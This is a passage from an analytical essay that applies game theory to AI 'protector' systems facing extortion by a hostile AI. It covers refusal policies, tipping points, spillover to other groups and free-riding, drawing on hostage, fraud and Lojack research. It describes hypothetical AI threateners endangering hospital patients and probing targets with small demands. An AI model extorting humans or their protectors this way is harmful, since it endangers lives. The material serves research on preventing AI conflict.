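# Free-riding among AI systems that protect humans and share a policy of refusing threats

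## What protector AIs are and why they might refuse threats

A *protector* is an AI system whose job is to keep a particular group of humans safe. If several protectors exist, each with its own group, a hostile AI can threaten one group and demand something from its protector. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to analyze whether the protectors should all refuse such demands and whether they would keep refusing under pressure. The situation is hypothetical, and hardly anyone has written about it directly.

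In a hypothetical case, four protector AIs guard different groups of people. One works for a small coastal state and guards its citizens. The others guard the patients of a hospital network, the crews of a shipping company, and a few thousand private subscribers. A fifth AI system gains access to the software that controls the hospitals' power supply. It threatens to cut the power tonight unless the hospital protector gives it a tenth of its computing capacity. Patients on ventilators would die. The other three protectors hear of the demand within minutes, and any of them could be threatened next.

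The patients are the hospital protector's *wards*, the humans it guards. The fifth system is the *threatener*, an agent that threatens to harm wards unless their protector gives it something. A *concession* is anything of value that the protector hands over in response, whether money, computing capacity, access to a system or a change of policy, and a protector that makes concessions is a *conceder*. A *refusal policy* is a rule, fixed before any threat arrives, of making no concessions. If the other three protectors follow such a policy, threateners may come to expect little from protectors in general, and the hospital protector benefits from that expectation even if it makes concessions itself. That would be *free-riding*, which means benefiting from the deterrence that others' refusals produce without risking the harm that refusing can bring. A concession may also endanger the other protectors'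 wards, but the case for refusing is easiest to see with one target and one threatener.

### When a threat pays

A threat is a gamble. Making it costs something, carrying it out may cost more, and the threatener gains only if the target concedes. Let G be the value of the concession, m the cost of making the threat and K the cost of carrying it out. Let p be the probability that the target concedes, and q the probability that the threatener acts after a refusal. On average the threat pays when

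pG > m + (1 − p)qK.

Against a target that is certain to refuse, p is zero. The left side vanishes, and the threatener can only lose.

Tobias Baumann, who writes on how to prevent conflicts that could cause suffering on a vast scale, uses a small example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob own $10,000 each, and each extra dollar is worth the same to them as the last. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. A companion piece, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, sets out where this can end:

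| Outcome | Alice has | Bob has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice makes no threat, or Bob refuses and she does not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses and Alice presses | $9,500 | $0 |

Making the threat costs Alice nothing in this example. If she always presses the button after a refusal, she gains $1,000 when Bob concedes and loses $500 when he refuses, so the threat is profitable on average if Bob concedes more than a third of the time. In a variant that Baumann also considers, pressing the button costs her $5,000, so Bob would have to concede more than five times in six.

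Once threatened, Bob compares a certain loss of $1,000 with a possible loss of $10,000, so paying is cheaper if he thinks the chance that Alice will press is above one in ten. That threshold falls to one in a thousand for a demand of $10 and rises to nine in ten for a demand of $9,000.

Baumann summarizes this in three ratios. The first is what the threatener can gain divided by what it can lose (2 in the example). The second is the target's loss from paying divided by how much more it would lose if the threatener carried out the threat (one ninth). The third is the harm to the target divided by the cost to the threatener (20). According to Baumann, extortion works well only if the first and third ratios are above 1 and the second is below 1. These are rules of thumb, and the first is loose because the target's expected behavior matters as much as the stakes. Even with the $5,000 button,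 where the first ratio is only 0.2, the threat is worth making against someone who nearly always gives in.

A target can also change the stakes. Suppose Bob has a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Her attack now costs her $2,500, so she profits on average only if Bob concedes more than five times in seven. But Bob has to be willing to lose another $1,000 after he has lost everything, and Alice has to believe that he is.

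A refusal policy directly affects p. If Alice knows that Bob never pays, she has no reason to threaten him, and he keeps $10,000 instead of the $9,000 he would keep if he were known to pay.

This reasoning is incomplete because Alice can commit herself too. If she can prove in advance that she will press the button after any refusal, and Bob learns this before he settles on a policy, he may decide to pay. Baumann finds no obvious solution even in the extreme case where two agents can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly. It is just as plausible that the threatener's commitment prevails as that the target's does.

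*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, models a victim who can resist or comply and a threatener who can accept or punish. Ellsberg observed that threats are hard to believe because carrying them out usually hurts the threatener too. A threatener can make its threat believable by binding itself irrevocably, by staking something it will forfeit if it backs down, by leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, or by seeming irrational. At least the first two methods seem available to a machine.

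A second gap is that the result for Alice and Bob depends on nobody else watching. The online essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* gives the example of a threatener with twenty targets, who may punish one known refuser to deter the other nineteen from refusing. Because carrying out the threat then benefits the threatener in later dealings, a reputation for refusing no longer protects the refuser.

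### Good beforehand, costly afterwards

Even without an audience, Bob's policy becomes hard to keep once he is threatened. Before any threat, being known as a refuser is worth $1,000 to him. Once Alice is certain to press the button unless he pays, refusing costs him $9,000 more than paying. The hospital protector is in the same position that evening. Its policy failed to prevent the threat, and it must now choose between giving up some computing capacity and endangering the patients on ventilators.

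Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best plan to announce beforehand is no longer the best thing to do when the time comes. *Time Inconsistency* (Mankiw, 2006), adapted from Mankiw's economics textbook, gives the example of governments that announce they will not negotiate over hostages, so that kidnappers have nothing to gain. Kidnappers can foresee that leaders will be strongly tempted to make some concession once hostages are in danger, so the announcement alone deters few of them. Mankiw's remedy is to take away the leaders' discretion, because a government that truly could not concede would face fewer kidnappings.

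How far the remedy works depends on conditions that Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler, both economists, were early to work out. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to ask when a government would want to tie its hands in this way. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, summarise the model. The government first decides how much to spend on deterrence, which sets the odds that a hostage-taking will fail for practical reasons. The terrorists then attack if they expect to come out ahead. A pledge never to negotiate stops them only if

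- they believe the pledge;
- the government knows in advance what refusing will cost it;
- the terrorists gain from concessions and from nothing else;
- the government has spent enough on deterrence that attempts to seize hostages fail.

Sandler and Arce consider all of these doubtful in practice. A government that has vowed never to make a deal may regret the vow if the hostage is important enough, and a fanatical group may gain publicity or martyrdom from a refusal. Governments with firm policies of refusal have also broken their word. The Reagan administration traded arms for three American hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974. States have since tried to hold one another to a policy of refusal, notably through UN Security Council Resolution 2133 of 2014.

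In the Alice and Bob example, how often refusal can fail and still be the better policy depends on the size of the demand. Suppose a known payer always receives one demand for $1,000, while a known refuser is usually left alone but sometimes loses everything to a threatener that is fanatical or badly informed. Refusing is better on average only if that loss happens less than one time in ten. If the demand is for $10, the loss must happen less than one time in 1,000. Small demands backed by terrible threats are therefore the hardest to justify refusing, so a threatener facing a protector of human lives has a strong reason to keep its demands small.

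The prospect of repeated threats favors refusing. Giving in encourages others to make threats, as Baumann points out, so the total loss can be far larger than the sum demanded. Someone who expects to pay five demands of $1,000 each does worse, on average, than someone who refuses and has a 40% chance of losing everything.

### How a threat differs from a bargain

A protector that refused every conditional proposal could not even buy medicine for its wards, so it needs a way to tell threats from ordinary bargains. The payoffs alone do not distinguish the two, because Alice and Bob both prefer his paying $1,000 to her pressing the button, much as a buyer and a seller both prefer a sale to no sale. The cases differ in what would have happened otherwise. If Alice had never thought of extorting Bob, he would have kept all his money.

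Philosophers have argued for decades about how to define that "otherwise". Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* traces much of the debate to a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. A threat proposes to make someone worse off unless they comply, and an offer proposes to make them better off if they do. Both definitions need a baseline, which can be the normal course of events or the morally required one, and the two sometimes differ. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes it a threat, though critics objected to giving the recipient's preferences so much weight.

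Suppose the fifth AI system had been interrupting the hospitals' power for months, then offered to stop in exchange for computing capacity. It could call this a maintenance contract. A protector that refused only threats to make things worse than they had recently been would have to treat the offer as trade.

A more practical test is whether the target would be better off if everyone knew that it never accepts proposals of this kind. Bob would be better off, since Alice would leave him alone. A hospital known never to buy medicine would be worse off, since suppliers would stop offering it any. The test also classifies the disguised maintenance contract as a threat, provided the interruptions began in the hope of payment. If the interrupter had another reason and would continue even without any prospect of payment, paying it to stop might be sensible, but a protector will often not know which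 case it is in.

Bob's counter-button is also a threat to do harm, but only in retaliation if Alice attacks first. Baumann suggests that people accept retaliation more readily than extortion because most of them benefit when attackers expect a response. A refusal policy as defined here rules out only concessions, so a protector is still free to retaliate.

### Where the question comes from

There is no particular reason to expect a single AI system to guard everyone. A state would be reluctant to entrust its citizens to a system that a rival controls. Companies have their own staff and customers to protect, and private users may want agents that answer only to them. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a future in which no AI system has a decisive advantage over the rest and no outside authority can enforce rules on all of them. Some of these systems may share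 human goals more closely than others. The paper's main subject is whether such systems could make promises that others would believe. Believable promises help to stabilise peace agreements, but they also make threats more effective.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Leskelä's essay, studies how advanced AI could lead to suffering on an enormous scale and has produced much of the writing on conflict between AI systems. Its *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that giving each system good aims would not be enough to prevent conflict. It draws an analogy to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe but came close to one anyway. Systems that different developers build separately may also start from different assumptions about one another, so that one makes a serious threat and the other takes it for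 a bluff. This mistake is dangerous for a protector with a refusal policy, because the protector will refuse and the threatener will carry out the threat.

Outside that group, Hammond and colleagues (2025) briefly discuss coercion and extortion in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of what can go wrong when many AI systems interact. Threats might target humans directly, for instance with private information uncovered by AI surveillance, or target AI systems that act for humans, for instance with hacking that limits what those systems can do. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can be used both to make threats and to resist them, as in refusing to negotiate with terrorists.

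Recent research has mostly pursued a different defence. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that makes some decisions for a person, and a rival that tries to coerce the agent by threatening to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the person's business. The paper proposes giving the agent a surrogate goal, so that it cares just as much about the rival burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn money instead, with the same chance of getting its way, and the person is not harmed if the agent refuses. The paper mentions never giving in as an alternative commitment, but says it leaves the other party worse off. Surrogate goals are a type of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that is meant to leave no party worse off than before. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer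 Update 2026* (2026) lists safe Pareto improvements as one of the group's two lines of research and does not list shared refusal.

A brief passage in Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* may come closest to the case of the four protectors. In his original example, Alice has a button that destroys $10,000 of Bob's money. He then changes the example so that the button destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people. If the ten act separately, Alice can probably extort them one by one. If they coordinate perfectly, each is a poor target, because Alice can extract little from any one of them and all ten may retaliate. Baumann says he is not confident whether dividing a target in this way helps or hurts it. He also expects some of those who would benefit from measures against extortion to leave the work to others.

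## How one protector's concession endangers other protectors' humans

If the hospital protector gives up a tenth of its computing capacity, the patients on ventilators live through the night and the other three protectors lose nothing. A week later, the fifth AI system may turn to the coastal state, the shipping company or the private subscribers with a demand it would not otherwise have made. Such an effect of one protector's choice on the safety of other protectors' wards is a *spillover*. A concession can cause one in four ways:

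- the threatener learns that threats work;
- the concession pays for more threats;
- it sets a price that the threatener then asks other protectors to match;
- a threatener that cannot tell conceders from refusers threatens everyone.

### The tipping point

Suppose that a concession is worth 10 to the threatener, that preparing a threat costs 1, and that carrying it out costs another 3. Suppose also that the threatener always acts after a refusal. It then gains 9 from threatening a conceder and loses 4 from threatening a refuser. Let q now stand for the share of protectors that concede. If the threatener picks a target at random, a threat is worth on average

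9q − 4(1 − q) = 13q − 4.

This is positive when q is above 4/13, or about 31%. With four protectors, the results are as follows.

| Conceders among the four | Average value of a threat | What the threatener does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −4 | Threatens nobody |
| 1 | −0.75 | Threatens nobody |
| 2 | +2.5 | Threatens all four |
| 3 | +5.75 | Threatens all four |
| 4 | +9 | Threatens all four |

If only one of the four protectors has a policy of conceding, it does no harm and never has to concede, because the three refusers deter the threatener. If a second protector adopts the same policy, the threatener starts threatening everybody. It collects 10 from each conceder and then attacks the wards of the two refusers, even though those refusers have changed nothing. Blame is hard to assign, since either conceder could truthfully say that its policy would have been harmless if the other had refused.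 The change is just as abrupt in a larger group. With 30 conceders among 100 protectors, the threatener loses 0.1 on average from a random threat, and with 31 it gains 0.03.

Cormac Herley, a computer security researcher at Microsoft, gives the same condition for online fraud in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012). If a fraudster gains G from each person who falls for a scam and loses C on each person who does not, attacking everyone is profitable when the share of people who fall for it is above C/(G + C). With G at 9 and C at 4, the threshold is again 4/13.

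The less it costs to make and carry out threats, the fewer conceders it takes to make threatening every protector profitable. If preparation cost 0.01 and execution 0.03, one conceder among 200 protectors would be enough. Spam comes close to this, but Herley (2016) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that people usually underestimate what crime costs the criminal. If attacks were free, criminals would attack every target continuously. Most types of attack can't reach many more targets at little extra cost, because each victim takes research or long persuasion. This evidence comes from human criminals, and a threatener that could automate the research and bargaining would avoid much of that cost.

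### Lessons, funds and prices

A real threatener does not know q and has to estimate it from what it sees. Suppose it starts with an estimate of 1/4, as if it had seen one of four demands succeed, so it holds back. If it then sees another protector concede, its estimate rises to 2/5 and a random threat looks worth +1.2. A refusal would instead have lowered the estimate to 1/5 and the value to −1.4. After the concession and one later refusal, a threat still looks worth about +0.3, and only a second refusal brings the estimate back below the tipping point.

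The more similar the threatener believes the protectors are, the more one protector's behavior reveals about the rest. A concession by the hospital protector would be strong evidence about another system from the same developer with the same instructions, but weak evidence about a system that a foreign government built separately.

This kind of learning depends on what looks like a concession. A doctor in Finland made this point in the comments on *Blackmail, continued*, an online post by Stuart Armstrong, who writes on AI safety and decision theory. Patients' relatives often threatened the doctor with complaints or bad press unless an elderly patient went straight to a nursing home. The doctor refused such demands, but sometimes the relatives wanted what was medically right anyway, and doing it looked like giving in. A protector has the same problem when it shares computing capacity with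 a former threatener for good reasons of its own.

A concession also gives the threatener resources for more threats. With resources of 4, it can threaten one refuser and carry out the threat. If its target concedes instead, it has 13, enough for three more threats even if all of them fail. *The Ecology of Terror Defense* (Keohane and Zeckhauser, 2003) treats a terrorist organization's capacity as a stock of money, weapons, recruits, know-how and support, and assumes that expected damage grows faster than the stock. If that holds for AI threateners, a threatener that gains a protector's computing capacity a tenth at a time adds more expected harm with the second tenth than with the first.

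Extra funds matter more to a threatener that is short of resources, or that would attack at a loss out of hostility, than to one that only wants profit and already has enough to make every profitable threat. In *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism*, the economists Lakdawalla and Zanjani (2002) doubt that such effects are large for global terrorist groups, because these groups' funding depends heavily on sponsor states and on old political or religious conflicts, and so may hardly respond to how well targets defend themselves. This doubt applies less to a threatener funded by concessions, and least to one that demands computing capacity, which it can use directly for the next threat.

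The size of the concession also matters. If the hospital protector gives up something worth 20, and the threatener expects the same from others, a random threat is worth 23q − 4 to the threatener. The tipping point falls to 4/23, or about 17%, so one conceder among four is enough to make threats worthwhile. Any concession worth more than 13 has this effect. But a larger demand can also lower q, because a protector that would give up 10 may refuse to give up 20.

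Kidnappers respond to news of high ransoms, according to the political economist Anja Shortland's article *Kidnapping for ransom works like a market* (Good Authority, 2016). When a victim's representatives quickly offer a large sum, word spreads and more kidnappings follow. In Somalia, her example, a few unusually high ransoms led to a surge in piracy that only a costly military intervention stopped. The average ransom for a ship there doubled between 2009 and 2011, according to The Economist's *How kidnapping insurance keeps a lid on ransom inflation*. Shortland observes that when someone pays too much too fast, future victims and their insurers bear most of the cost. The person who overpays gets a hostage back sooner and has little reason to bargain harder.

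### When the threatener can tell protectors apart

So far the threatener has known at most how common concessions are. If it knows each protector's policy, it threatens only conceders, since threatening a conceder is worth 9 to it and threatening a refuser is worth −4. This makes refusers much safer whenever q is above the tipping point. In the case with two conceders, the two refusers go from certain attack to safety. But a lone conceder among three refusers is now threatened, whereas before the threatener left all four alone.

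A concession can still indirectly harm protectors that refuse threats. The threatener may use what it gained to attack them for reasons other than profit, or may conclude from the concession that other protectors only claim to be firm and would give in to a worse threat.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose that the threatener judges each protector separately, using a clue, such as the wording of its public statements, that 80% of conceders and 20% of refusers show. If one of four protectors is a conceder, a protector that shows the clue has a 57% chance of being a conceder, so threatening it is worth about +3.4. A protector that doesn't show the clue is not worth threatening.

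| What the threatener can observe | One conceder among four | Two conceders among four |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only how common concessions are | Threatens nobody | Threatens all four |
| A clue that is right 80% of the time | Threatens the conceder with 80% probability and each refuser with 20% | Threatens each conceder with 80% probability and each refuser with 20% |
| Each protector's policy | Threatens only the conceder | Threatens only the two conceders |

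A poor clue about which protectors will concede harms refusers when conceders are rare, because it leads to threats that would not otherwise have been made, and some of these reach refusers by mistake. When conceders are common, a poor clue benefits refusers.

Herley's fraudsters make many such mistakes. In one of his examples, a successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs, and one person in ten is a potential victim. The fraudster can rank a random potential victim above a random non-victim 90% of the time. The most profitable plan is then to attack about a quarter of the population, even though two thirds of those people yield nothing. When an AI refuses a threat, the threatener carries it out, so mistakes like these would harm the humans the AI protects more than an unwanted email harms its recipient.

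When victims become rarer, fraudsters have to be choosier, and they can miss most of the victims who remain. Herley calculates that a tenfold drop in the share of potential victims can reduce the number that a fraudster finds by a factor of 1,000. Attackers also have to find a good number of victims before they can learn to recognize them. Each concession helps them do this, because it reveals what a conceder looks like and how common conceders are.

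Attackers can also get victims to identify themselves. In "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?", Herley argues that a far-fetched story about West African riches puts off everyone except the most gullible, so the scammer wastes little time on people who would never pay. A threatener could do something similar by sending every protector a small demand and noting which ones comply. Small demands are the hardest to justify refusing, but a protector that gives in to one may identify itself as a target for a larger one.

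Once a threatener can recognize conceders, one protector's refusal can also endanger other protectors' humans. Suppose the threatener can make only one threat at a time and is equally likely to target either of two conceders. If one becomes known as a refuser, the threatener is certain to target the other, so the new refuser makes its own humans safer by diverting the threat to the other protector's humans.

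### Visible and hidden precautions

The economists Lakdawalla and Zanjani model this diversion in terrorism. In their model, terrorists divide a fixed budget among many targets. When one target visibly protects itself, attacking it becomes less productive, so the terrorists move part of their budget to the others. Because each target ignores the danger it creates for the others, it spends more on protection than is best for the group.

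The result reverses if the terrorists know only the average level of protection. They then have no reason to prefer one target to another, so they spread their budget evenly, and protecting one target no longer diverts attacks to others. Protection can still discourage terrorism as a whole, for instance by making it harder to fund, but because all the targets share that benefit, each has too little reason to protect itself.

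Evidence for the hidden case comes from Lojack, a radio transmitter concealed inside a car. If the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. American cars carried no outward sign of the device, so installing it did not make thieves any less likely to take that particular car. Yet Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that Lojack's presence was associated with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a more modest fall in the rest of the state. They estimated that the benefit to society of one more device had been as much as 15 times its cost in high-crime areas.

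Three more Lojack devices in a central city prevented about one theft a year, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary of the same research. The owner who paid for a device and the insurer together received less than a tenth of the total benefit.

In Mexico, Ford installed the same device in certain models in four states from 2001, and its dealers advertised which models had it. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, estimated that the risk of theft for these cars fell by 48%, which prevented about 119 thefts a year. But thieves stole about 22 more cars of the same models each year in states that the system did not cover. So roughly a fifth of the prevented thefts shifted to other owners, whereas in the United States owners without the device had become safer.

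Whether a protector's refusal helps or harms other protectors' wards depends on what threateners can observe. If they know only that most protectors refuse, each refusal helps to keep q below the tipping point and protects everyone, while each concession endangers everyone. If they know which protectors refuse, a refusal mainly protects the refuser's own wards and may send threats toward conceders, while a concession does little direct harm to refusers. Even when threateners cannot tell who refuses, the policy deters them only if they know it exists, just as American thieves could not spot a Lojack but knew that the device existed.

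The Mexican figures also bear on how much diversion to expect. In the simplest version of Lakdawalla and Zanjani's model, terrorists never give up, so all the effort that one target repels goes to the others. In the 13q − 4 model, the threatener stops once it no longer gains from threats. The Mexican thieves behaved more like this threatener, since most of the prevented thefts did not reappear elsewhere. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear rise in thefts of other models, probably because many thieves wanted parts for particular cars. By analogy, an AI threatener that needs computing capacity gains little by turning to a conceder that has only money. Car thieves do not make threats, though, so the comparison shows how information directs an attacker toward targets but is weak evidence of how often extortion would move.

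### Refusers as examples

A known refuser is no longer a poor target when other targets are watching, as in the earlier example of a threatener with twenty targets. Lakdawalla and Zanjani mention in passing that terrorists might value destroying a well-defended target because it shows what they can do. Every target would then want to be slightly less well defended than the others. Armstrong makes the equivalent point about refusal in *Blackmail, continued*.

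His example is American plea bargaining, in which, as he describes it, prosecutors threaten the accused with an absurd number of charges to get them to plead guilty to a lesser one. For this to work, the prosecutor occasionally has to take someone who rejects the offer to trial and obtain a ridiculous sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that he will never accept such a deal is therefore not safe, because the prosecutor can make him the example.

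By the same arithmetic, an attacker loses 4 by threatening a known refuser and carrying out the threat. If the attack frightens other protectors into making x additional concessions, each worth 10, the attacker's net gain is −4 + 10x. The attack is profitable when x is above 0.4, so one extra concession for every two attacks is enough. If every other protector is equally firm, x is zero and the attacker loses 4. A refuser's wards are therefore in danger because other protectors might give in.

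Terrorist kidnappers seem to reason this way. Good Authority's article reports that they often torture or kill citizens of countries that refuse to negotiate, to raise the pressure in parallel negotiations over other hostages. The article gives no figures, but it describes the spillover that Armstrong fears.

Armstrong's refusers follow updateless decision theory, under which an agent sticks to the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its own situation. If everyone reasoned this way, all would refuse and nobody would make threats. If everyone were rational and could read everyone else's mind, threateners would see that punishing committed refusers does not frighten the rest, and would leave the refusers alone. Armstrong thinks neither condition holds in the real world, and concludes that even a perfect updateless reasoner must sometimes give in.

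Commenters on the post disagreed about whether refusers could avoid threats by making themselves recognizable. One proposed that they set up a common fund against blackmail and clearly signal their membership. Another replied that numbers matter, and that 10 refusers among 1,000 ordinary agents would still be vulnerable. In the 13q − 4 model, a random threat in that population is worth almost 8.9, and 700 of the 1,010 agents would have to refuse before such threats were no longer worth making. A third commenter said numbers don't matter if refusers can credibly distinguish themselves.

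The most interesting reply was that a refuser's safety depends partly on what conceders believe, which the refuser does not control. Even if the threatener can recognize refusers, conceders must also believe that it can. If they see a refuser go unpunished and do not understand why, they may expect the same treatment and start refusing too. The threatener would then lose money, so it has a reason to punish even a refuser that it recognizes. In the four-protector case, the coastal state's protector might prove its policy to the fifth AI system, and the state's citizens might still be attacked because the subscribers' protector had not understood the proof.

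Another objection was that real threateners may ignore signals of refusal. One commenter suggested that a typical prosecutor behaves like a short computer program that threatens many charges, accepts a guilty plea if one comes and otherwise seeks the maximum, whatever the defendant signals. Another commenter replied that prosecutors follow this routine because it works, so they would drop it if it stopped working. The first commenter agreed, but thought that a small minority of refusers would not be enough to change the routine. Either most targets would have to signal credibly that they refuse, or punishing refusers would have to leave the prosecutor worse off. Similarly, a simple AI threatener could keep attacking refusers long after a more careful one had given up.

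Armstrong's later essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* adds that the balance depends on how many agents are on each side. A single target facing many possible threateners does well to resist, since no other target is watching. Armstrong expects several stable patterns when there are many agents on both sides, and finds the outcome hard to predict. The four protectors, like the twenty targets, face a single threatener, which is the worst situation for refusers.

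A threatener with many targets may be able to make them all give in without punishing any of them. In *The Prisoners' (Plea Bargain) Dilemma*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2010) ask how prosecutors with the resources for only a few trials get most defendants to plead guilty. They compare the defendants to a battalion of unarmed soldiers facing an opponent with one bullet. If the soldiers charged together, they would win and lose at most one man, but the opponent can stop them by threatening to shoot whoever moves first.

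The prosecutor's equivalent is a public list of priorities. The defendant at the top knows that the threat of trial is real, and pleads guilty. The prosecutor hasn't had to hold a trial and can turn the same threat on the next defendant. The fewer trials the prosecutor can hold, the clearer the list has to be. A concession thus endangers others in a fifth way, by leaving the threatener's capacity to do harm unused. If the fifth AI system can mount only one attack, and the hospital protector refuses, the attack falls on the hospitals and those under other protectors' care are safe from it. If the hospital protector concedes, the system can threaten the shipping company with the same attack.

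## Why each protector is tempted to let the others do the refusing

An AI protecting a hospital may serve its own patients best by conceding to a threat, even if it understands how conceding endangers other people. Its patients get the whole benefit immediately, while most of the later harm falls on people whom other AIs protect.

### One concession, two totals

Suppose that saving the patients is worth 10, that the demand costs 2, and that the concession causes later harm of 12, which falls evenly on the four protectors' wards. If the hospital protector counts only its own patients, conceding is worth

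10 − 2 − 3 = +5.

For all four groups together, it is worth

10 − 2 − 12 = −4.

Refusing therefore costs the patients 5 and spares everyone else 9.

Now suppose the threatener makes the same demand of each protector. The table shows how one protector's wards fare compared with when all four refuse.

| Other protectors that concede | If this protector refuses | If this protector concedes |
| --- | --- | --- |
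| 0 | 0 | +5 |
| 1 | −3 | +2 |
| 2 | −6 | −1 |
| 3 | −9 | −4 |

In every row, conceding is better by 5. Yet if all four protectors concede, each group ends up at −4, when it would have had 0 if all had refused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player has a choice that is best for it whatever the others do, but all are worse off when all make that choice than when none do. A free-rider, which concedes while the other three refuse, gets the +5 in the top row. It saves its own wards, and they suffer only their share of the harm from that one concession. A lone refuser gets the −9 in the bottom row.

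The dilemma exists only for some levels of harm. A concession brings a net benefit of 8 before counting any later harm. If the later harm is below 8, conceding is best for everyone. If it is above 32, each protector's quarter share is more than 8, so even a selfish protector refuses. Between 8 and 32, conceding is better for each protector but worse for the group. Dividing the same people among more protectors widens this range. With a later harm of 12, a single protector of everybody would bear all of it and refuse, but two protectors would bear 6 each and both concede.

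The figure of 10 also depends on the threatener being certain to act after a refusal. If there is an even chance it is bluffing, conceding is worth 5 − 2 − 3 = 0 to the hospital protector. A protector that counts only its own wards will therefore concede whenever it thinks the threat is more likely real than not.

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023), a research agenda on how advanced AI systems could cooperate, describes repetition as the best-known way out of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that the threatener repeatedly returns to all four protectors, and that they all refuse until one concedes, after which they all concede forever. A protector that concedes first gains 5 once and loses 4 in every later round. It does better to keep refusing if it values each round at more than 5/9 of the one before, allowing for the chance that there is no next round.

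Conitzer and Oesterheld doubt that repetition is enough to sustain cooperation. They point out that some games, such as nuclear war, happen only once. Cooperation can also be brittle, and they cite a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a betrayal travels through a social network. As conditions gradually change in that model, the largest group that can keep cooperating suddenly shrinks from everyone to no one.

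### An experiment with shared deterrence

Colombier, Masclet and colleagues (2009), in *Global Security Policies Against Terrorism and the Free Riding Problem*, tested a similar temptation on 80 students at the University of Rennes. The students played in fixed groups of four for 40 rounds, each taking the part of a country. Everyone started with 6,000 units of money and received 20 tokens a round, worth one unit each, to divide among three uses:

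- Shared deterrence lowered the chance of an attack on anyone in the group. The chance was 70% if nobody contributed and 54% if everyone gave everything.
- Private protection left that chance unchanged, but made an attack less likely to hit the student who paid for it and more likely to hit the others.
- Tokens kept for other purposes simply added to the student's money.

The victim of an attack lost 600 units. A token spent on shared deterrence therefore saved the group 1.2 units on average, but only 0.3 of that went to the student who spent it. A token spent on private protection saved its owner roughly 4 or 5 units, all at the expense of the other three students. The group would have done best if everyone had spent every token on shared deterrence, but a purely selfish student would have spent every token on private protection.

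| Average tokens per group and round, out of 80 | Shared deterrence | Private protection | Kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sanctions or rewards | 11.32 | 53.14 | 15.52 |
| Students could punish one another | 35.86 | 32.31 | 11.83 |
| Students could reward one another | 54.89 | 18.75 | 6.34 |

Without sanctions or rewards, the groups put only about 14% of their tokens into shared deterrence, which lowered the chance of an attack from 70% to about 68%. Contributions also declined as the game went on. But students gave more after rounds when the others had given more, which a purely selfish player would have no reason to do.

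Punishment and rewards both raised contributions, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Punishment lowered average final earnings from 3,989 with neither option to 3,264, while rewards raised them to 8,040. The earnings with rewards are inflated because each unit that a student spent on a reward gave the recipient four. How penalties and compensation might support a refusal agreement is a separate question.

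The experiment is good evidence that people underpay for shared deterrence, at least when private protection pays as well as it did here. It is weaker evidence about extortion, because the attacks were drawn at random and nobody could buy them off. The students also risked modest sums of their own money, while a protector would risk other people's lives.

### Protectors that value everyone equally

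If the hospital protector cares as much about the shipping crews as about its own patients, it counts all 12 of the later harm. Conceding is then worth −4, so it refuses. Partial concern can also be enough. In this example, a protector refuses once it gives other protectors' wards more than 5/9 of the weight it gives its own.

However, the figure of 12 applies only if the other protectors are refusing, so that the threatener learns something new from the concession. If threats are already common, one more concession may add only 2 units of harm. Conceding is then worth 10 − 2 − 2 = +6, even to a protector that values everyone equally.

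Suppose, for illustration, that the second concession does the most harm because it makes threatening everybody profitable, as in the earlier tipping-point model.

| Other protectors that concede | Harm added by one more concession | Value of conceding to an impartial protector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12 | −4 |
| 1 | 14 | −6 |
| 2 | 6 | +2 |
| 3 | 2 | +6 |

This game has two stable outcomes, one where all four protectors refuse and one where all four concede. In either case, no protector wants to switch alone. Universal refusal is better, with a total of 0 against −2, but impartial protectors that are all conceding can't easily get there one at a time. If one returns to refusing, the total falls from −2 to −8, and a second brings it to −10. The total rises to −4 when a third refuses and to 0 when the fourth does. The protectors therefore have to change together, and each has to believe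 that the others will.

A fairly small doubt about whether the others will refuse can lead an impartial protector to concede. Suppose it thinks that the other three will either all refuse or all concede. Compared with refusing, conceding is worth −4 in the first case and +6 in the second, so the protector concedes if it puts the chance of the second above 40%. The doubt may be about the others' values. An impartial protector that believes the other three are selfish expects them to concede, so it concedes too.

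There is also pressure against building impartial protectors, because people who pay for protection may not want a system that would sacrifice them for strangers. If the other three protectors refuse, the fourth's owners gain 5 by having one that counts only its own wards. They would gain less if the threatener could recognize such protectors, since it would then single theirs out.

### Nearly the same goals

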